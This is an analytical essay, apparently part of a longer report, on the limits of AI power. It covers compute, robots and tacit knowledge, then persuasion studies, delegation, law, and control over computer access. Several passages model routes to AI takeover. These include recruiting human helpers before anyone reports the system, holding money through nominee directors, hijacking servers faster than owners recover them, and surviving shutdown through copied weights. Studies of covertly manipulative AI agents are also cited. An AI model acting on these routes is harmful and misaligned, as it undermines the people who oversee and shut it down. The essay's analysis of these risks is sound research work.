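Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means $\rho = -3$. With equal weights, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. The researchers also found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months.

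The study covers mostly public code, leaves out much of the software that companies write for themselves, and measures quality only indirectly. Its elasticity of 0.25 also depends on current tools and could change. In the study's model, AI output that needed no human review would remove the limit at that stage, and a system able to take over the later stages would face different bottlenecks.

Narayanan's lecture in AI as Normal Technology suggests a way to understand the result. He divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing the code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, each engineer would finish 1.5 times as much, which is not far from the measured 1.3.

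Inside AI companies, the scarce physical input is computing power, or compute, for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers can substitute for compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the companies' mix of the two changed between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, and when Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers could hardly make up for a shortage of compute.

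With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, a hundredfold increase in research effort would raise research output about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and not at all if it is zero. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which result is right. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

Bottlenecks also affect how fast cognition itself could grow. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports the AI Futures Project's argument that cleverer researchers can ease the compute bottleneck by using compute more efficiently. The project estimates that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms rather than more hardware. Better algorithms can therefore partly replace hardware, but researchers found them while their supply of hardware was also growing rapidly. *The Economics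 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that feedback loops in which AI improves AI may weaken over time if labour, data or compute fails to keep up.

### Experiments and practical know-how

Some steps consist mainly of waiting. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and that no amount of computation in a laboratory can replace the trials. If a company spends 3 years designing a drug and 12 years testing it, designing the drug in a day would shorten the process from 15 years to about 12.

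But better thinking can also help the company choose which drugs to test. If better choices raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs, though each would still take 12 years.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI could also learn more from each experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor cited self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly the cars could gather experience. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay shows how much data earlier systems needed, not how much driving requires. I think this reply is good, even though a teenager also has sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving. It works less well for medicine, where some side effects take years to appear.

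Experiments also take practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice can supply it. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, participants could use a well-equipped laboratory, but they received training only in safety and in using language models. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

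Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results favored AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

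Mistakes in thinking, as well as clumsy hands, contributed to the disappointing result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Among people without AI, those who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully. But the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. The trial didn't test what AI could achieve by directing experienced technicians.

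Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to write down. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith thinks nobody, even at Zeiss, knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows only some of them. He argues that if there were a blueprint, China would have stolen it by now. China has a similar advantage in refining rare earths, where its companies have spent forty years accumulating small chemical techniques.

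Smith thinks AI systems will eventually be able to acquire tacit knowledge. A refinery could put cameras and sensors on its workers and equipment, and an AI system could study the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results. This would depend more on processing a lot of data quickly than on brilliance. It would also require access to the factory. An American refinery could record its own staff, but Zeiss has good reason to keep a rival's sensors out. The rival would have to rediscover Zeiss's tricks by experiment, which would take months and use up glass and machine time.

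### Robots, energy and materials

An AI system needs machines to move things without relying on people, and general-purpose machines are still rare. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

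Denain and Rivière then supposed that demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could do most manual work. With unlimited money, new factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. All the reducers the world now makes would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could "clearly" be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

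A robot running day and night would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If robots worked as well as people, three million of them could do the work of about 12 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. But the estimate of three million robots assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly ignores robots that help build more robots, so very capable AI might exceed it.

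Better AI might also make existing machines more useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about what holds today's robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly the AI that controls them. Lee thinks their hardware is also far from good enough compared with human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it.

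Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook. So even fairly crude hardware can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it. To the extent that Binder is right, $C$ and $P$ in the formula are not really separate, because more cognition makes crude machines useful physical inputs.

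Lee's other concern is how long robots last. The number at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by their working life in years. At 3 million a year, robots that last ten years would build up to 30 million. If each lasted only a week, fewer than 60,000 would be working at any time. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. An AI system might design sturdier joints, but finding out whether they last ten years takes a long time, even with tests that speed up the wear.

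Energy and materials would probably limit the speed of an expansion more than its eventual size. Binder calculates that even in an economy devoted to building robots, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but thinks solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, though growth would be slower. He is less concerned about minerals, since mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would barely slow growth.

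That is reasonable for materials that people can get more of by paying more. But an input's small share of costs doesn't show that its supply is easy to expand. Reducers are a tiny part of the economy too, and a shortage of them could still stop a robot factory.

### Law and reorganisation

New technology may also be slow to produce results because people have to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan divides the process into four stages: developers improve the underlying capabilities, companies turn them into products, early adopters learn how to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

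His model is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machinery through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced steam power with electric power, which didn't help much. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and also changed how they hired and trained workers.

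The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions such as hospitals, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised software for predicting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that a system people can talk to like a colleague fits into existing work much more easily than earlier software did. The study is good evidence that early adoption is fast, but weaker evidence that hospitals adapt quickly, because doctors can consult a chatbot without any change to how the hospital is organised.

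A capable AI system could avoid much of the 40-year delay by starting a new company, which would have no old factory to rearrange. But it would still face delays in changes that require many parties to agree. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though everyone can see the harm the delay does. Even if an AI system designed a better replacement, those parties would still have to agree to adopt it.

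Binder thinks regulation would slow automation but couldn't stop it, because the profits would be enormous and the work could move to whichever country allowed it. That may be true of robot factories, but moving to another country doesn't help an AI system whose goal is tied to one place. For example, a system whose goal is to treat patients in France needs French approval.

### The case for rapid industrial growth

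So far, cognition has mostly had to work around limits on the supply of physical inputs. The AI Futures Project expects AI to expand that supply. It accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry than in office work, especially where robots and rebuilt factories are needed, but thinks AI could overcome them by helping with the engineering and the bureaucracy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution.

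Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for a podcast, describes how superintelligent systems might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones before there were enough robots. Kokotajlo expects great pressure to do this, since whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain a huge economic and military advantage. The workers in Hong and colleagues' laboratory benefited far less from their AI advisers, but those were much weaker systems, and pouring concrete allows more error than assembling DNA.

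Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He started with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings each industry uses. In his model, he replaced human workers with robots and chips made by those same industries, then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

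Today's economy has little use for extra factories because there would be nobody to work in them. About four-fifths of output goes to consumption, and most investment replaces things that wear out. If factories could also make their own workers, it would be worth reinvesting much more of their output. Binder estimates that a \$30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a \$30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in about six weeks. If it worked at half speed and was out of service half the time, it would take about 24 weeks, not counting power and repairs.

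This is consistent with the formula at the start of the section, even when the inputs are strong complements. At $\rho = -1$ and with unlimited cognition, output is twice the physical inputs. If those inputs double every year, output grows eightfold in three years. With a bottleneck, growth therefore depends on how fast the scarce input can grow, which may be slow or fast.

The calculation describes an economy that is already automated. Binder expects slower growth during the transition, with overall production taking several years to double, because hardly any suitable robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years, which is more than Denain and Rivière expect in the first three years after a surge in demand.

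More importantly, he assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. He doesn't think current systems are close to that.

Binder also answers the objection that some jobs will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could all move to that task and leave the other nineteen to machines, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But this assumes that people can switch jobs easily. If the remaining task were polishing mirrors at Zeiss, former lorry drivers could do little to help at first.

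### Keeping the hardware running without people

An AI system needs physical inputs to exist as well as to achieve its goals. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she called a "self-sufficient AI population". It would consist of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

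The systems would have to keep power stations and the grid running from the start, and repair the buildings that house their chips. Chips wear out, so the systems would also need to make new ones. That means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, and etching circuits onto them with lithography machines that use Zeiss's mirrors. They would need robots for nearly all of this, factories to make the robots, and spare parts for the factories. To keep growing, they would have to find new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran out.

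Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He has seen simpler machines spread slowly. Delivery robots were still uncommon six years after he saw them working well on a university campus, although they needed no great breakthrough. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype as capable as a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

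Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is so profitable. She also expects future systems to be good at working out the rest by trial and error. She doesn't think AI would necessarily need humanoid robots, since very capable systems might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

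Neither forecast rests on a detailed count of the work involved. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that tens of millions currently keep AI running. If it takes 20 million full-time workers, about 5 million robots working day and night could match their hours. That is less than two years' production at the upper end of what Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by 2030. The number of robots may therefore be less of an obstacle than what they can do and where they are. Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, who would have to be on site. If a factory needs ore from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

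An AI system wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to gain a great deal of power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work, though those people could stop doing it. She and Lee can both imagine an earlier stage in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this would still take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra wants to track how many people are needed over time, because once the number fell to a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

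## Persuasion, trust and authority

People need a reason to follow an AI system's instructions. The haulage firm's drivers will take a new route because the firm employs them and the dispatcher speaks for the firm. If a stranger texted them a better route, most would ignore it. Much of infrastructure consists of arrangements like this, including official positions, contracts, bank accounts and legal standing (the right to own property, make agreements and go to court). Unlike a lorry's engine, these arrangements work only while enough people go along with them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that people who make forecasts about very capable AI often treat human institutions as impurities for the technology to dissolve.

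Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many others to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. His example is Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Physicists are better than almost anyone at abstract reasoning, but they don't run the world. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers mostly train AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those has little to do with power.

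Once people hold an office, their power comes from the office rather than their cognitive ability. When a new American president takes office at noon on inauguration day, the old president loses the authority to give orders and the new one gains it, though neither person's ability has changed. Getting the office takes allies, money, luck and persuasion, and the test scores of Swedish politicians suggest that it also takes some cognitive ability. An AI system could learn many of a campaigner's skills, but it could not become president, because the American constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35.

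The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, in reply to Patel, that powerful people do use the highest intelligence available, by hiring physicists. This supports the idea that cognitive capability adds to power, but the employer gets most of the benefit. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The bomb existed because of their work, but the decision to use it was President Truman's, and the petition had no effect on it.

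Having authority over people does not ensure that they report accurately. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus gives the example of Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on reports from informants, spies and officers, all of whom had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear. Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover leave out such problems and assume that people will be easy to use. A capable system might catch more lies by comparing thousands of reports, but it would still depend on people who could mislead it.

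### Persuading people in conversation

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence brings much skill at manipulation. They argue that it helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But dogs can't follow arguments and small children can follow few, so both are poor models of an adult voter or a bank manager. Dog owners also often get the bone back by offering something better.

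The best evidence on adults comes from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The researchers compared their changes of opinion with those of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something non-political.

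| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher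 than the AI average.

Much of the AI models' lead came from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could hardly tell which claims were false.

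These results undermine Barak and Edelman's doubt, at least for typed argument between strangers, where expert humans perform well below the best possible level. But the AI models won by supplying more material, and the experiments give no sign of the uncanny insight into individual minds found in stories about manipulation. The advantage may also be smaller in speech, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and most listeners would interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people the audience already trusts, such as friends and doctors, may persuade better than the strangers they tested.

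In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' effect. The stakes were low compared with the firm's real campaigns for the charity, which had raised about £36 per donor.

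### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

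An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect faded by the same proportion every month, 82% would have to remain after one month to leave the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten. Most of the fading therefore probably happens in the first few weeks, while a small remainder lasts much longer, though the two studies used different models.

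Whether the fading of persuasion matters depends on what the persuader wants. A persuader who wants a payment, a signature or a vote needs the person to agree only on the day they act, while one who wants authority needs people to keep obeying for years, even when they would prefer not to. An AI system could try to keep people persuaded by talking to them every week, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

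Opponents can also attack the persuader's credibility. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. A real campaign could repeat such a warning for months, which might weaken the effect further.

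### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction than Barak and Edelman did. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The £1 donations therefore don't test their prediction, although they show that AI can change what people do as well as what they believe.

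Two other studies come closer to testing it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk to a neutral AI agent or to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards harmful choices. In financial decisions, 62% of those with the manipulative agent moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral agent. In emotional matters, such as resolving a quarrel, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study gave the model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, then asked participants to commit money based on their final opinion. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but its success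 varied between topics and countries. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful.

Neither study compared AI with skilled human manipulators, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still untested. It may remain so, because it would be unethical to run an experiment that ruins its participants. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that real cases already contradict the prediction, citing suicides linked to chatbots and a man whom an AI companion may have encouraged in a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are a serious warning about vulnerable users, but nobody knows what those people would have done without the chatbots. Cult leaders and con artists have also persuaded people to ruin themselves, so the cases don't show that AI is better at this than people are.

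An AI system might not need to be better, because it can approach far more people than any confidence trickster. But each approach also risks exposure. Suppose each person it contacts agrees to help with probability $h$, reports it with probability $r$, and otherwise ignores it. The expected number of helpers it recruits before the first report is

$$\frac{h}{r}$$

If one person in 1,000 would help an AI system with something plainly criminal and one in 100 would report it, the system would recruit an average of 0.1 helpers before the first report, with a 9% chance of recruiting anyone. If the request looks like an ordinary paid errand, perhaps 20% would accept and one in 1,000 would report it, so the system would recruit an average of 200. A single report may not stop the system, just as email fraud continues even though victims often report it, but requests that look like normal business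 would still work far better.

### Gaining authority by being useful

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will believe very capable AI systems because people usually benefit from doing so. On this view, a system can gain influence without deceiving or defeating anyone, so the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman working on a reluctant customer, is the wrong one.

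A simple model shows why people might defer. Suppose a manager who approves or rejects loans is right 70% of the time, an AI adviser is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 34% of the loans, and the adviser is right in

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

of those disagreements. If the adviser improves to 99%, it is right in 98% of them. Unless the manager can tell which disagreements are the exceptions, giving way every time produces the best results. The manager still signs the papers, but the adviser in effect makes the decisions. Its record on ordinary loans is no guarantee, however, for an unusual decision or for one where the adviser has some reason to mislead.

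Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which explains how a decision would improve something measurable such as market share, from an AI chief executive, whose long-term strategy people would have to follow blindly. They doubt that sensible company boards would accept an AI chief executive, since boards already find it hard to judge human ones. But an adviser that nobody overrules has much the same influence as a chief executive. According to a reader's account in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan, a leading sceptic of AI power, has described a fairly near future in which chief executives defer to AI on most or all big decisions.

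So far, firms and governments have mostly handed over narrow, frequent decisions to software. Ride-hailing companies let it set prices and assign drivers, and Elkus describes how Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to manipulate it into raising fares. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's "robodebt" scheme automatically demanded money back from welfare recipients based on a crude averaging of their yearly income. The government later accepted that the method was unlawful and agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Robodebt is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system would have to prove itself in minor matters before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The software was neither clever nor reliable, but the government gave it authority over people's incomes because it was cheap.

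Some announcements overstate how much authority an AI system has been given. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for the system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI already has access to consequential decisions, citing the American military's wide use of AI and the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of an Anthropic model. Both examples show how much governments want the technology, but neither identifies any decision that officials have stopped making.

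### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument that delegation could go much further. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability or on AI systems that seek power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights.

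If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind, and companies that profit from replacing workers use their money to influence politics and culture. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

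Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing power, which is different from an AI system achieving its goals. Thousands of systems working for competing firms could together leave people with little influence, even if no single system achieved its goals or had any beyond its current task. So even if the argument is right, it wouldn't follow that a more capable system could take control for its own purposes.

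In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them never organise serious opposition, which would be historically unusual. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke movements, conflicts and reversals before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

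This is a reasonable criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that resistance in one area meets pressure from the others, as when voters try to protect jobs and the companies that gain from automation lobby against them. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and his own examples support both sides. Fear of falling behind in war helped create the American military-industrial complex, and a similar fear about AI could speed up delegation. The disagreement is mostly about whether people would act together before they lost the means to, and neither side has much direct evidence.

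### What the law allows

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system treats an AI system as one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out personhood for AI.

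An AI system therefore can't own money, and banks must identify the person or company behind an account. But an AI system can control money. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its funds, and the network doesn't check whether the holder is a person. A company can also give an agent a payment card, though the money still belongs to the company.

Contract law is more permissive. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which automated systems can form a contract that no person has reviewed, and the contract binds the people or companies using the systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to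 pay.

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being, and a British company needs at least one human director. But directors can take an AI system's advice on everything, as long as they still meet their duty to judge it themselves. European data protection law recognises some influence of this kind. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and in 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

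The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might already let a program run a company without people. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement binding it to follow the program's decisions, and then leave the company. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days.

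It would be simpler for an AI system to find a willing person. One adult can open a bank account, register a company and sign whatever the system drafts, and some people are already paid to be listed as directors for owners who want to stay hidden. With this help, the system could do most of what a small business can. But the helper may be liable for what the company does, and so has a reason to check the system's instructions or refuse them. The helper also legally controls the money, and the system couldn't sue to get it back. Someone who holds £1 million for a fee of £2,000 a month would have to stay honest for almost 42 years to earn as much as they could steal today. If the system split the money among ten people at the same fee each, they could earn their shares honestly in a little over four years. But the fees would total £20,000 a month, and any of the ten might reveal the arrangement.

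## Access to computer systems and the power to withdraw it

The haulage firm's AI system can read the delivery records because the firm gave it a login. If it found a manager's password and used it to open the payroll, it would also have access that nobody had granted. The firm could end either kind of access by closing the account, but it would have to discover the payroll access first. The access people grant a system, the access it can gain without permission, and the access people can withdraw are therefore three different things. A board can cancel an AI assistant's authority over the company's finances in an afternoon, but an agent that has broken into a forgotten server might keep its access for years because nobody checks that server.

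### What an AI system runs on

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, that does nothing until processors run it. Leading models need many specialised processors at once, usually in a data centre. The processors need electricity, and the system needs network connections and accounts on other computers to affect anything beyond the computers it runs on. People can cut off any of these, but no single cut removes everything.

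| Resource | Who can usually cut it off | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | The company that owns or rents the servers | Copies of the model on other people's servers |
| Electricity | The data centre's operator or its power supplier | Other sites, and this one while backup generators run |
| Network connections | The data centre's operator or its internet provider | The model, which keeps running but can't reach outside |
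| Accounts, passwords and keys | The company that issued them | Other accounts, and any data the system has already copied |

An operator who can't find every stolen password can disconnect the network or the power instead, but this works only for copies of the AI system on machines the operator can disconnect. A developer that runs a model only on servers it controls can stop every copy, as long as nobody has stolen the weights, but if it publishes the weights, it can't stop the copies that other people have downloaded.

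### Does ownership set a limit?

Since people own everything in the table, one could argue that better thinking gets an AI system only what the owners give it, sell it or fail to guard. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. Becoming ten times better at mathematics doesn't give a system more processors, and whoever owns the ones it uses can switch them off.

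The counter-argument is that owning a computer doesn't guarantee control over who uses it. Anyone can get into a server with the right password, or by finding a software flaw that makes a password unnecessary, and finding either is cognitive work. An attacker also learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, whereas a drug company waits years for the results of a trial. In the formula that combined cognition with physical inputs, breaking into computers would have a weight on cognition close to 1, so if better thinking brings large returns anywhere, it should do so here.

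Ownership matters more after the break-in. An intruder can use a server without owning it, but the owner can still wipe it or unplug it. How much the intruder holds therefore depends on how fast it gains servers and how fast it loses them. Suppose each server it controls leads it to $g$ new ones per day, and owners recover a fraction $w$ of its servers each day. If it starts with $N_0$ servers, then after $t$ days it has

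$$N(t) = N_0 \, e^{(g-w)t}$$

With $g = 0.10$ and $w = 0.05$, the number grows twentyfold in 60 days. If owners recover 20% a day instead, the intruder has about 1/400 of the original number after 60 days.

Greater capability would probably raise $g$, and would lower $w$ if it made the system better at avoiding notice. But when one owner publishes a flaw, thousands of others can close it within days. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers. The network collapsed but was back by November.

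### When a system has to pay for power

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) treats power as something an AI system can acquire only by using resources it already holds. He was responding to Bostrom's thought experiment in which a system whose only goal is making paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

Gans uses a model economy that economists call the jungle, where the strong simply take what the weak own. People have strengths $s$ from 0 to 1, and $f(s)$ describes how much people of each strength own. The AI starts with a strength of 0 and no resources. Raising its strength to $y$ costs $c(y)$, and each further increase costs at least as much as the one before. It can then take everything that people weaker than $y$ own, so it chooses $y$ to maximise

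$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

If a little more strength always gains the AI more than it uses up, meaning that $f(s) > c'(s)$ at every $s$, the AI continues until it has taken everything. Otherwise it may stop partway.

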